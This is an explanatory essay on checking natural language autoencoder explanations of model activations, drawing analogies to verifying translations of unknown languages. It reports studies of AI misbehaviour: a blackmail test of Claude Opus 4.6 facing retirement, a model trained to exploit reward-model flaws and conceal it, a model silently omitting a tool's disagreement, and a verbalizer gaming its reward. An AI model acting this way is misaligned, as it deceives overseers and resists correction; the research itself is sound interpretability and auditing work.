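Lek and colleagues suspected that the reconstruction reward overlooks some kinds of true information. An NLA scales every activation to length 1. Suppose that an explanation z fits several activations, whose average is μ(z). The reconstructor has to make a single guess, and the smallest average squared error it can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

so only the average matters. Take four equally likely activations in two dimensions, pointing right, left, up and down. Their average is zero and the error is 2. An explanation that says "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four, but the average of left and right is also zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer earns nothing for being informative.

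Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and trains it to remove the noise. Suppose the true activation points right, at (1, 0), and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 along each axis moves the copy to (0.55, 0.50). From the copy alone, "right" has a probability of 51% and "up" 44%, so the best estimate lies between them and has a squared error of about 0.44. Adding the explanation "horizontal" raises the probability of "right" to about 96% and reduces the error to about 0.01. Flow-NLA rewards the verbalizer for the sum of such improvements over many noise levels.

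The table compares it with the standard method, using the same measures as before.

| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard (%) | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA (%) | Properties, standard (%) | Properties, Flow-NLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 | 60.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 78.4 |

Writing defects also fell by between a third and a half. The explanations were about as useful as before on most measures, but slightly worse for predicting whether the Qwen and Apertus models would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Most claims are still unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly keeps the rate of unsupported claims from rising during training, and leaves it near or below its level after the example summaries. The reward still depends only on the activation, so a false word that helps to remove the noise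 can still earn reward. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs may account for part of the improvement.

### Claims that the reconstruction ignores

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto measured how much individual claims matter to the reconstruction score. The test changes one claim in an explanation to a false or different alternative and leaves the rest alone. If an explanation mentions King Jungjong, the edited version might mention another king. The reconstructor then processes both versions, and the claim counts as grounded if the change lowers the score by more than a set threshold. The score is 0 for a reconstruction no better than one made for some other activation, and 1 for a perfect one.

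On web text, explanations from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. When Dingeto tried one language model as the editor, it often rewrote the words around the intended claim too, which made the share of grounded claims look about seven times as large. The model used for the final audit changed only the intended claim 99.3% of the time.

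These percentages are lower bounds because the reconstructor is not very sensitive. In a related control, the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the audit also detected only 28% of grounded claims, the true share would be about 2.1% / 0.28 = 7.5%, and more than nine in ten specific claims would still have no detectable effect on the score.

Most of the missing details may not be in the activation. After correcting for guessing, simple probes recovered specific facts from a single activation about 6% of the time, compared with about 18% for the gist. If so, the verbalizer has to guess when it names a detail. It probably names details anyway because the summaries it learned from are full of specific examples, and because a wrong detail can still convey the right theme. For example, the single word "Jungjong" indicates to the reconstructor that the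 text concerns Korean royal history, whether or not the text mentions that king.

This would explain what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found when they deleted claims. Reconstruction worsened most when they removed true claims, less with false but related ones, and least with unrelated ones. They took this as weak evidence that the reconstructor can distinguish true claims from false ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that the result reflects how close the claims are to the subject, and that true claims matter most because they are usually the closest. They point out that if truth were what mattered, false claims should help reconstruction equally little whether or not they were close to the subject.

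Dingeto trained the verbalizer with a reward for grounded claims. The reward went up, but a separate audit found no more grounded claims than before. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. Having an outside judge choose the most truthful of five explanations reduced the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%.

### Private codes

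It is hard to know what an activation from real text contains, so Dingeto also trained small models on made-up stories with five details each. In one kind of story, a name, a place and an object come before the point where the program takes the activation, and an activity and an ending come after it. The activation can't contain the activity or the ending, because the model hasn't read them yet and the program picks them at random.

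In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and she later juggled and found a bead. The standard NLA described it as a story about Mia at the market with a mirror, who later painted and found a shell. This explanation scored 0.94. The table shows how much the score fell after changing each detail, and compares this with an NLA for a target model trained with RECAP, Dingeto's method.

| Detail | True value | Standard NLA | Fall in score | NLA after RECAP | Fall in score |
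|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 | Mia | 0.33 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 | forest | 0.32 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 | compass | 0.33 |
| Activity (later) | juggle | paint | 0.14 | juggle | 0.00 |
| Ending (later) | bead | shell | 0.00 | acorn | 0.00 |

For the standard NLA, the only true detail hardly affects the score, while three false ones affect it a lot. "Paint" matters most, although the activation contains nothing about the activity, so the reconstructor must be getting some other information from the word. Dingeto calls such wording a private code, and it appeared in all five standard training runs. For the details involved, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 30 to 80 percentage points.

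The swapped Klingon translators had a private code too, since only their own return network translated "minor success" back to *qapla*. A return network that had learned the meanings of the English words elsewhere would produce *qapmach* and expose the mistake. Dingeto applied the same idea by passing the explanations to an independent reconstructor, one never trained on that verbalizer's output. For details that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the drop wasn't simply due to a worse reconstructor. Another reconstructor, trained on differently phrased descriptions, gave similar results.

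RECAP changes the target model and leaves the NLA's training as it was. During the target model's training, developers add small linear predictors that try to read chosen facts from the activation, and train everything on the combined loss

L = L_language + w · L_facts

where L_facts measures the predictors' mistakes and w sets how much they count. This encourages the model to keep the chosen facts in a form that is easy to read. In the made-up stories, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, with no private codes in any of the five runs. The target models' language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001. In the table, the NLA still invents the two details that come later, and got "juggle" right by luck, but changing them has no effect on the score.

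The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. The chosen facts were mainly whether each of 64 common content words had occurred in the last stretch of text. When an NLA for the RECAP model named such a word, it was right 44–46% of the time, compared with 0–6% for NLAs of ordinary models. A new probe on the activation was more reliable than the explanations, scoring a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto also edited explanations to insert false words that barely lowered the reconstruction score. The probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, while the probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

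RECAP requires developers to choose the facts in advance and know the right answers during training. It gave no advantage for words outside the chosen list, and most of its benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. It ensures that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. For Klingon, developers would need labelled facts about what the texts mean, which they don't have. They could train the model to keep track of which Klingon words it had seen, but a probe for that information would not show whether *qapla* means a great success or a minor one.

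### Identifying and describing

The false claims in the experiments so far are about the text, which people can check by reading it. NLAs are more valuable for what they reveal about the model, and Šekrst and Geld think false claims are a worse problem there. In their hypothetical example, an activation is explained as one that "fires on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part helps to identify the activation, but the second, which describes what the activation does, may add nothing that the reconstructor needs. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction.

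A description can be true without explaining what the model did. When a model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it represents Texas before answering "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first shows how the model arrived at Texas. If a reconstructor recovered only Texas from either phrase, both would score the same. Researchers learned what role Texas plays by replacing the model's representation of it with one of California, after which the model answered "Sacramento".

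Denamganaï tested whether explanations that identify an activation also describe it accurately. The true account of an activation always scored higher than accounts of other activations, so the explanations did identify their activations. But when compared with fluent accounts containing one, two or four false claims, the true account scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, against 50% by chance. The reconstruction is too imprecise to separate them reliably. Changing one word fragment turned the reconstructed vector by about 1.6°, while the reconstruction already missed the real activation by about 22°.

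An implausible explanation can still identify an activation. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) changed the example summaries that an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B first learns from. When the summaries consisted entirely of implausible statements, reinforcement learning still brought reconstruction to nearly the usual level, and 99.3% of the statements in the resulting explanations were implausible. The NLAs were somewhat more robust to milder changes, such as adding irrelevant statements or giving the summaries a particular mood. In practice, plausible explanations depend heavily on plausible examples, and a good reconstruction score can't confirm that the examples were right.

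The explanations have been useful despite these problems. Their themes are much more reliable than their details, and Fraser-Taliante and colleagues advise reading for themes and confirming any findings by other means. In their example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the NLA's explanations kept mentioning Russian well before the model replied in it, and before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious hint. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" still produced a Russian reply. The explanations led the researchers to suspect something they would hardly have thought to ask about otherwise, and then to find it: training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

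In another test, they gave an auditing agent a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model and hide that it was doing so. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause of its behaviour without access to the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. So the explanations pointed to something true that was otherwise hard to find, despite their false details.

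Šekrst and Geld accept that NLAs are good at suggesting hypotheses. They object that in these cases researchers could check the hypotheses against training data or an objective they had planted. There might be no such check for a model that may be deceiving people of its own accord. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations mention being tested more often when the model is being tested. This shows that something in the model differs between tests and ordinary use, but it could be a belief about being tested or a response to prompts that look artificial.

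A theme may also be too coarse to answer the question that matters. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a tool the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, and didn't mention that the tool had disagreed. The explanations included references to deception, which would fit either a model that planned to mislead the user or one that only registered the mismatch. The researchers favoured the second reading because the references appeared only at the misreported answer, not in the words before it.

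## How can a translation be checked when nobody can read the source?

When NLA explanations kept mentioning Russian, researchers could look for the cause in the model's training data. Developers with a Klingon archive have only the archive and their translator's English output. They can still check the output for patterns that a made-up translation would lack, or compare it with other translations and with events outside the archive.

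### Why fluent English proves little

The simplest check is to ask a person or a language model how good the English is. This can miss a translation that is fluent but wrong, as three of the researchers behind the mermaid theory showed in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025). They had language models translate a Wikipedia article from Santali, an Indian language with little text online. The English version of the article is about a railway line in the city of Patna. GPT-5's translation was about the railway, but GPT-4's was about the Sarna religion and included census figures, and GPT-3.5's was about forest people and wild animals.

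A reader who knows no Santali can't tell from the openings which translation is real. The Sarna version is a failed translation, but it looks plausible because an article in Santali might well describe a religion of the region's indigenous peoples.

Automatic ratings have the same weakness. Paradise and colleagues asked a language model to rate translations of whole articles out of 100 without a reference translation. Over 94% of the translations by GPT-5 and by GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, scored 90 or more, and GPT-4o-mini did better than GPT-5. When the rating model could compare these highly rated translations with a reference, it gave many of GPT-4o-mini's a 0.

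An invented passage can read better than a faithful translation, because a faithful translator has to keep everything in the source, including details that sound odd in English.

### The shuffle test

Paradise and colleagues propose a check that still uses only the English but is harder to pass by inventing. They call it ShufflEval, after an older test of whether a text is coherent. It has four steps:

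1. Divide each source text into segments, such as paragraphs or the turns of a conversation.
2. Translate each segment separately, without giving the translator any of the others.
3. Show a judge the translated segments in their true order and in a shuffled order, and ask which reads more naturally.
4. Repeat this with other shuffles, and work out how often the judge prefers the true order.

For a text with k translated segments t₁, …, t_k, the score is

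score = 1 − [1 / (k! − 1)] Σ ρ(t₁ … t_k, t_π(1) … t_π(k))

The sum runs over the k! − 1 shuffled orders π. The value of ρ is 1 if the judge prefers the shuffled order and 0 if the judge prefers the true one. Guessing gives an average score of 0.5, so a higher average is evidence that the translations preserve some information from the source.

Suppose a Klingon conversation has three turns, which a faithful translator renders as (a) "Did the captain win at the river?", (b) "Yes, but he lost his ship" and (c) "Then how will he get home?" There are five shuffled orders to compare with the true one.

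| Shuffled order | How it reads | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| a, c, b | The second question comes before the news that prompts it | 0 |
| b, a, c | "Yes" answers nothing | 0 |
| b, c, a | "Yes" answers nothing, but the judge overlooks this | 1 |
| c, a, b | "Then" refers to nothing | 0 |
| c, b, a | "Yes" is no answer to "how" | 0 |

With one mistake by the judge, the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

Now suppose another translator renders the same three turns as remarks about a market, a beehive and the rain. The judge may still prefer some orders to others, but those preferences are unrelated to the true order. If the judge ranks all six orders consistently, the score is equally likely to be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The inventing translator therefore scores at least 0.8 on a third of such conversations by luck, but its average over 100 conversations would exceed 0.57 only about 2% of the time.

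Step 2 matters because a translator that receives the whole text can invent a coherent story. Given the whole railway article, GPT-3.5 wrote about forest people and animals throughout. When it received the six paragraphs one at a time, it wrote about forest fires, a Santal uprising, inequality, a council of elders, a thirsty crow and a man who lies to a tiger, which don't form a single article in any order. GPT-5 also received each paragraph alone, and wrote about the railway every time. A shared topic would not be enough to show that the translations are accurate, since a translator could turn every paragraph into something about railways. The test therefore checks paragraph order, which such a translator could not reproduce.

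### How well the scores match real quality

To find out whether the test works, Paradise and colleagues used languages for which they had references. They chose ten languages with small Wikipedias and took the first six paragraphs of ten articles from each. Fifteen language models translated these excerpts, which gave 1,500 pairs of article and translator. For each pair, GPT-5 compared the true order with ten random shuffles. It made each comparison twice, with the two options swapped, because some models favour whichever option comes first. GPT-4 separately scored each translation against the English version of the article.

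They also had GPT-5 invent ten languages quite unlike human ones. The speakers of one are shards of rock that talk through vibrations in the ground. In this experiment, the segments were sentences, and the translators received a long description of each language and its speakers. The table shows how closely the shuffle scores correlated with the reference scores.

| Scores compared | Low-resource languages | Invented languages |
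|---|---|---|
| Each article and translator | 0.54 | – |
| Average for each translator | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Average for each language | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For a single translation, the relevant correlation is 0.54, which means that differences in shuffle score account for about 29% (0.54²) of the variation in reference scores. Paradise and colleagues suggest that averages correlate more strongly because noise cancels out. The scores are noisy because ten shuffles are a small sample and the English articles are not always translations of the originals. The high correlations for averages suggest that the test can rank translators or compare languages, given enough text, but they are based on only 15 translators at most and ten languages of each kind.

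The score also depends on the judge. Given six paragraphs from ordinary English articles, GPT-3.5 picked the true order 61% of the time and GPT-5 96%. On the references for the invented languages, GPT-5 was right 94% of the time. Even a perfect translator would therefore usually score a little below 1.

### Where shuffling misleads

A perfect translator can fail the test if the source has no natural order. In a made-up example from Paradise and colleagues, cows keep telling each other "I'm here. Where are you?" and one of them mentions that it is hungry. Shuffling these lines makes almost no difference, so a flawless translation scores about 0.5. A low score can therefore mean that the translator is bad or that the speakers have little to say.

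A translator that renders very little of the source can also pass. If every segment began with its number in the sequence, a translator that rendered only the numbers would get a perfect score. Paradise and colleagues reply that anyone who read the output would notice. A translator that recognises only greetings would be harder to notice. If each three-turn conversation opens with a greeting and the translator invents the other two turns, the judge will reject the four orders in which the greeting comes late and guess between the remaining shuffle and the true order. The expected score is (4 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.9.

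Consistent mistakes are even harder to detect. If a translator swaps "salmon" and "herring" throughout a conversation, every question still comes before its answer. It could probably replace most nouns this way without much effect on the score, because words like "yes", "then" and "but" would still indicate the order.

A translation can also read well despite wrong details. In two GPT-5 translations of the railway article, passenger trains began running in 1974, whereas in the English article they ran until 1974. Unless the Santali article also gives 1974 as the starting date, GPT-5 reversed the meaning. The surrounding paragraphs still read well in order.

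### Four translations in sealed packets

Two translators working separately are unlikely to invent the same story. In 1857 the Royal Asiatic Society in London used this idea to test whether anyone could read Assyrian cuneiform. The proposed system of reading let one sign stand for different syllables in different places, and sceptics thought this would allow almost any interpretation. According to Torres Torres, the Society held the test to overcome general academic scepticism.

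The idea came from William Henry Fox Talbot, who sent the Society a sealed translation of a newly published inscription. He pointed out that if scholars simply endorsed Henry Rawlinson's translation after it appeared, doubters would attribute their agreement to Rawlinson's authority. The Society then asked Rawlinson, Edward Hincks and Jules Oppert for their own sealed translations, and a committee opened the packets and compared them. Talbot and Rawlinson had worked through all 54 paragraphs of the inscription. Hincks had translated 28, and Oppert had translated 21 from a poorer copy. The table gives their versions of one sentence, about an enemy with five kings.

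| Translator | The enemy | What the five kings had done |
|---|---|---|
| Rawlinson | 20,000 Muskayans | Held Alza and Purukhuz for 50 years without paying tribute |
| Hincks | 20,000 Muskians | Occupied Alji and Puruluji for 50 years |
| Talbot | 20,000 men of the city of Sirki | Taken the tribute in Alzi and Burulizinash for 50 years |
| Oppert | 20,000 men of the land of the Moschi | Ruled over the 50 tribes of Alzi and Burupzi |

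The committee found such agreement in most parts of the inscription, but some disagreements were large. Rawlinson had the king hunting wild buffaloes, Hincks had him hunting elephants, and Talbot left the word *amsi* untranslated. Rawlinson also read 300 fugitive heretics where Hincks read 300 fugitive female slaves.

How much the agreement proves depends on how independent the translators were. Suppose that each has a 50% chance of reading a word correctly, and otherwise picks one of ten wrong readings at random. If p is the chance of being right and w is the number of wrong readings, then

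P(right, given that they agree) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)² / w)

This comes to 0.25 / 0.275, or about 91%. But if the second translator adopts the first's reading 80% of the time, the figure falls to 53%, and their agreement is almost no evidence that the reading is correct.

The four translators had not copied each other, but they shared some assumptions. Three of them gave nearly identical readings of a list of 39 countries. H. H. Wilson, the Society's president, attributed this at least partly to their shared use of sign values that Rawlinson and Hincks had proposed. The translators' agreement about what the sentences meant is better evidence, because sign values alone don't tell you what the words mean. But the translators could all draw on the language's similarity to Hebrew and on names from the Bible, and nobody would have that help with Klingon.

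The committee also noticed that where the versions differed in important ways, each translator had often marked the passage as doubtful. A similar comparison could test the hedges that Christiano wanted from a Klingon translator. If a model's expressions of doubt are honest, they should appear mostly where independent translators disagree.

Developers could train several translators from different random starts and compare them. If the archive doesn't determine which of two fish is the salmon, about half of the translators should choose each one, and the split would reveal the ambiguity. The comparison would not reveal a mistake that all the translators share. If they have the same prior, for example, they may all misread the aliens whose fathers nurse the young. The two GPT-5 versions of the railway article show both effects. They disagree about 1962–63, where one describes renewal of the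 line and the other describes two new roads, but they agree on the doubtful date of 1974.

### Events outside the text

A translation may also imply something that people can check without reading the source. If a Klingon chronicle appears to report an eclipse in a given year, astronomers can calculate whether there was one. Passing this check supports the translation only to the extent that a wrong translation would probably have failed it.

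An article by R. E. Tyrwhitt in the same volume of the Royal Asiatic Society's journal gives an example. The Greek historian Herodotus wrote that day turned to night during a battle between the Medes and the Lydians, and that both sides then wanted peace. Scholars thought the battle took place between 630 and 580 BC, and astronomers had found three eclipses in that period that were total somewhere in the region. If Herodotus had named a year, a mistranslation that produced a random year from the period would have matched one of the three only 6% of the time. But he gave no year, so some eclipse was bound to fit. Leading astronomers of the time held that only the eclipse of 585 BC could have been total where the armies met. Tyrwhitt preferred 603 BC and argued that a large partial eclipse would have frightened the soldiers enough. Readers who can reinterpret "night" like this can keep a date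 that the calculation would otherwise rule out.

For animals, the outside evidence could be location, water temperature or feeding. Suppose whales dive within a minute of 20% of their calls, but within a minute of 25 of the 30 calls that a translator renders as "Let's dive". We would expect about six of the 30 by chance, so these calls almost certainly have something to do with diving. They could still mean "I'm hungry" or "Goodbye", which would predict the same dives.

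Paradise and colleagues include such evidence by replacing the shuffle score with a more general loss ℓ(T, Z), which measures how poorly a translation T fits the observations Z. They leave combining the two to future work.

### Asking the speakers

Developers who can interact with speakers can choose which evidence to collect. If they could ask a speaker for *eog* and see which fish arrived, they would immediately learn which fish the word means, something they might never learn from an archive. In principle, the answers to 17 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one translator from 100,000.

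With animals, researchers usually use playback, which means playing recorded sounds and watching how the animals respond. Paradise and colleagues collect reasons for avoiding it. Sperm whales broke off feeding dives when they heard killer whale calls. Marmosets that heard friendly calls became friendlier to each other for a while, and researchers might have mistaken this effect of the recordings for the animals' normal behaviour.

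They also argue that observation can replace interaction in the early stages. In their model, one team runs n experiments, each of which supplies b bits towards identifying the best translator. A second team only observes. Each of its observations costs a fraction ε of an experiment, and its whole budget is 1/c of the first team's. With a probability of at least 99%, the loss of the second team's translator exceeds that of the first by no more than

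√( εc (3b/2 + 10/n) )

If each experiment rules out half of the remaining translators, then b = 1. If also c = 4 and an observation costs 1/2400 as much as an experiment, the difference is at most about 0.05 when n is large. The observers collect 600 observations for every experiment and spend a quarter as much in total as the experimenters.

The model measures both teams by the same loss, which leaves out the main advantage of asking questions. If the loss is the shuffle score, both teams may have an excellent translator that swaps salmon and herring, and the bound will not reflect the mistake. Paradise and colleagues accept that interaction may be particularly useful for fine distinctions and for situations that rarely or never occur in the recordings.

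Neither kind of team can work with a dead language or a one-way message from another star. Even where conversation is possible, it helps only if someone asks questions whose answers would differ under rival translations.

### Readers who know only one language

People already have to judge translations into languages they can't read, usually by having a machine translate the result back. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested this with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. Three bilingual physicians had already judged whether the translations were adequate and how dangerous any mistakes were.

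All the physicians first decided without help. Then 35 of them saw each translation turned back into English by Google Translate. The other 30 saw an automatic rating system's label for each translation: consistent with the source, keeps most of the meaning, or keeps only some of it. The table shows, for some of the sentences, how many physicians decided correctly.

| Instruction | Clinical risk of the translation | With back-translation (%) | With a quality label (%) |
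|---|---|---|---|
| Resume epilepsy drugs | Life-threatening | 97 | 80 |
| Take two antibiotics for a week | High | 94 | 53 |
| Surgeons have drained your knee | High | 91 | 37 |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89 | 40 |
| Avoid ibuprofen and aspirin | Mild | 31 | 23 |

The labels often gave no clear warning. Of nine translations with at least moderate risk, seven received one of the two better labels.

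Over all the sentences, however, the labels helped more. Mehandru and colleagues used a score that adds a physician's confidence for each right decision and subtracts it for each wrong one. The average rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with labels and from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation, which was not a significant change. The back-translation group did better on bad translations and worse on good ones, so part of its success with dangerous sentences may come from a general reluctance to trust the translations. Mehandru and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which back-translation made people booking hotel rooms more confident without making the translations better.

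Comparing two versions of a long text is tiring, and a reader may miss the one word that matters. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, have a language model list the facts in the source sentence and write questions about them. The model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation. With N questions, the score is

AskQE = (1/N) Σ D(answer from the source, answer from the back-translation)

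where D measures how similar the two answers are. If the source reads "Take two tablets a day with food" and the back-translation has "ten tablets", the answers to "How many tablets?" share no words and score 0. The answers to "With what?" match and score 1, which gives an average of 0.5. The user can also read the questions and see what went wrong.

Ki and colleagues tested this by inserting errors into good translations of health information about COVID-19 in five languages. With word overlap as D, translations with spelling mistakes scored 0.815 on average, and those with an altered meaning scored 0.496. Harmless errors therefore lowered the score by nearly a fifth, so a mismatch is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove a mistranslation. On real errors, AskQE led to better decisions about which translations to accept than other automatic scores did, but Ki and colleagues simulated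 those decisions instead of asking people to make them. AskQE can also miss an invented detail that changes none of the answers, because its questions come from the source.

The physicians had two advantages that Klingon's developers lack. They knew what the message was supposed to mean because it started in English, and their return translator had learned from human translations, so a wrong Chinese word usually came back as a wrong English one. The developers could also translate English into Klingon and back, but a swapped pair of networks would pass that test unless the return network came from a separate training run and had not learned the same swap.

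### Rehearsing on languages with known translations

Developers can also test a whole method on a language that people know. They hide the translations, train the translator as they would for Klingon, and then compare its output with the hidden translations. Most experiments on unsupervised translation have worked this way. These trials can show how often the method fails and whether a check like the shuffle test would have detected the failures.

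Hiding the translations completely is difficult. Paradise and colleagues used Wikipedia articles created after 1 June 2024, but the English versions could be older. A model that had read the English article about the Patna railway might recognise it from a few names. Even the source texts for Talhi, one of the invented languages, contained their English translations, which the researchers had to remove.

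Success in one language may also be a poor predictor of success in another. Kim and colleagues' unsupervised system did far better from German than from Gujarati. Paradise and colleagues' invented languages are stranger than either, but their translators had a description of the grammar and vocabulary. Their results support the shuffle test as a measure of translation quality, but they are not evidence that anyone can translate such a language from unpaired text. A better trial for Klingon would withhold the description too and use many languages, including some on which the method fails. Developers could then see what shuffle scores the failed translations received before deciding how far to trust a similar score for Klingon.

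The table applies each check to the five degenerate solutions: consistent relabelling, hidden information, copying, giving only the gist and fluent invention.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the English alone | Copying | The other four |
| Shuffle test | Copying; invention of whole passages; hidden information, if the visible English has no natural order | Consistent relabelling; gist only; single invented details |
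| Independent translators | Hidden information; relabelling and invention, unless the translators share the mistake | Copying or gist only, if all of them do it |
| Events outside the text | Copying; hidden information; relabelling or invention that changes a prediction | Gist too vague to predict anything; mistakes about things nobody recorded |
| Interaction with speakers | Any of the five, if the testers ask about the right thing | Mistakes that make no difference to the speakers' responses |
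| Back-translation or questions, with an independent return translator | Relabelling; hidden information; gist only; most invention | Copying; with questions, added details that change no answer |
| Withheld references | All five, in the test language | Faults that appear only in the unknown language |

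## How can a description of a model's internal states be checked?

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learns in a simulated setting that an engineer named Kyle is about to retire it, and that Kyle is having an affair. The test checks whether the model will blackmail him. In one transcript the model does not, and its written reasoning never mentions a test. But an NLA explanation of its activations includes the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

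Anyone with the transcript can check whether it mentions an engineer named Kyle, but there is no such record for checking whether the model found the scenario suspicious. Denamganaï distinguishes three kinds of claim that an explanation can contain, and the table illustrates them with this case.

| Kind of claim | Example | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About the input | The engineer's name is Kyle | The transcript |
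| About the activation | The activation carries the information that the scenario looks staged | Other measurements of the same activation |
| About the model's processing | The model holds back because it suspects a test | Experiments that change the model's input or internal state |

People who audit models mostly care about the last kind, which is the hardest to check.

### Rewriting and comparing explanations

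The easiest checks use only the explanations and the reconstructor. To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, translated them into French and shuffled their bullet points. A reconstructor that relied on a code in the exact wording should do much worse after such changes. Reconstruction was only slightly worse, and the gap did not widen during training. Reconstruction became much worse when they condensed an explanation to two or three sentences or removed its contradictions, but those changes also remove information, so the drop isn't clear evidence of a code.

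Denamganaï used a language model from outside the NLA pair to paraphrase explanations written by a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The median paraphrase moved the reconstruction 2.1% as far as substituting an explanation from another conversation would. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far, though shuffled English also loses some of its meaning.

Paraphrasing can miss a code that lies in the choice of false facts. Suppose an NLA places a character at a market when the story puts her in a forest, and the reconstructor has learned to use that false detail. A good paraphrase would still place her at a market, so the reconstructor could still use the detail.

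Deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have more confidence in claims that recur. They ran the NLA on the last ten positions of each text and counted how often the claims in the final explanation also appeared in the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. In five conversations where Opus 4.6 replied in the wrong language, the explanations mentioned that language well before the reply, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. However, neighbouring explanations can repeat the same mistake, because they come from the same verbalizer reading activations from almost the same text.

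Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give somewhat more independent evidence. An SAE breaks an activation into a small number of features from a learned dictionary, and people or language models label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations generally agreed strongly with SAE features but often made more specific claims than the features could confirm.

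When a rigged tool returned 492 and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, the explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model read the original problem, and the model drew on this earlier answer more strongly than on the tool's result. The graph supports the explanations' account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't settle whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

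### Picking out an activation and judging a claim

Denamganaï's study, a draft from October 2026, separates two abilities that people can confuse when they rely on a reconstruction score. Identification means telling which activation an explanation belongs to. Discrimination means telling apart true and false accounts of the same activation. An auditor needs discrimination, but NLA training rewards only identification.

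Denamganaï's explanations won all 320 comparisons with explanations from other conversations (identification), but only 60.2% of comparisons with versions in which one claim was altered (discrimination). The 95% interval for the second result is 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

One explanation says that the user is asking about trademark compliance. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" makes one of its nine claims false. On average, a change like this increased the reconstruction error by 0.06°, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78°. A true explanation in new words therefore tends to score worse than a false one in the original words, and no cut-off on this score would accept the first and reject the second.

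The scoring should have favoured the NLA, because it used the real activation, which a human reader can't interpret, and the reconstructor had trained with the verbalizer that wrote the explanations. But the experiment counts the NLA's original explanation as true, and Lek and colleagues found that explanations gain more and more unsupported details during standard training. If the original claim was already false and was replaced with another false claim, the reconstructor's scores shouldn't favour either one, which would pull the result towards 50%. The test may understate how well the reconstructor recognises true claims.

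### Editing an explanation to change the model

A stronger check is to change the model's state and watch what it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation that mentions a rabbit before Opus 4.6 completes its couplet, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, AR, and subtracted one result from the other:

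Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

This difference is a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to an activation to change the model's behaviour. They added it to the activation h at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the reconstructor gives (0.6, 0.7) for the original explanation and (0.9, 0.3) for the edited one. Then Δ is (0.3, −0.4). With α = 0.5, the added vector points the same way but has length 2.5, which makes it (1.5, −2), and the activation becomes (4.5, 2). Any error that the reconstructor makes equally on both versions cancels out in the subtraction.

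With a large enough α, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding Δ, had no effect on Opus 4.6. The replacement worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier researchers had located the planning. So the method may fail because it edits the wrong layer, even if the explanation is right.

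The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the vector might just make that word more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ruled this out in a second experiment, where the edit didn't mention the answer. There, a user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a line of code that rewards even ones. Adding that line changes Opus 4.6's answer from always odd to almost always even, and the model never mentions the reward.

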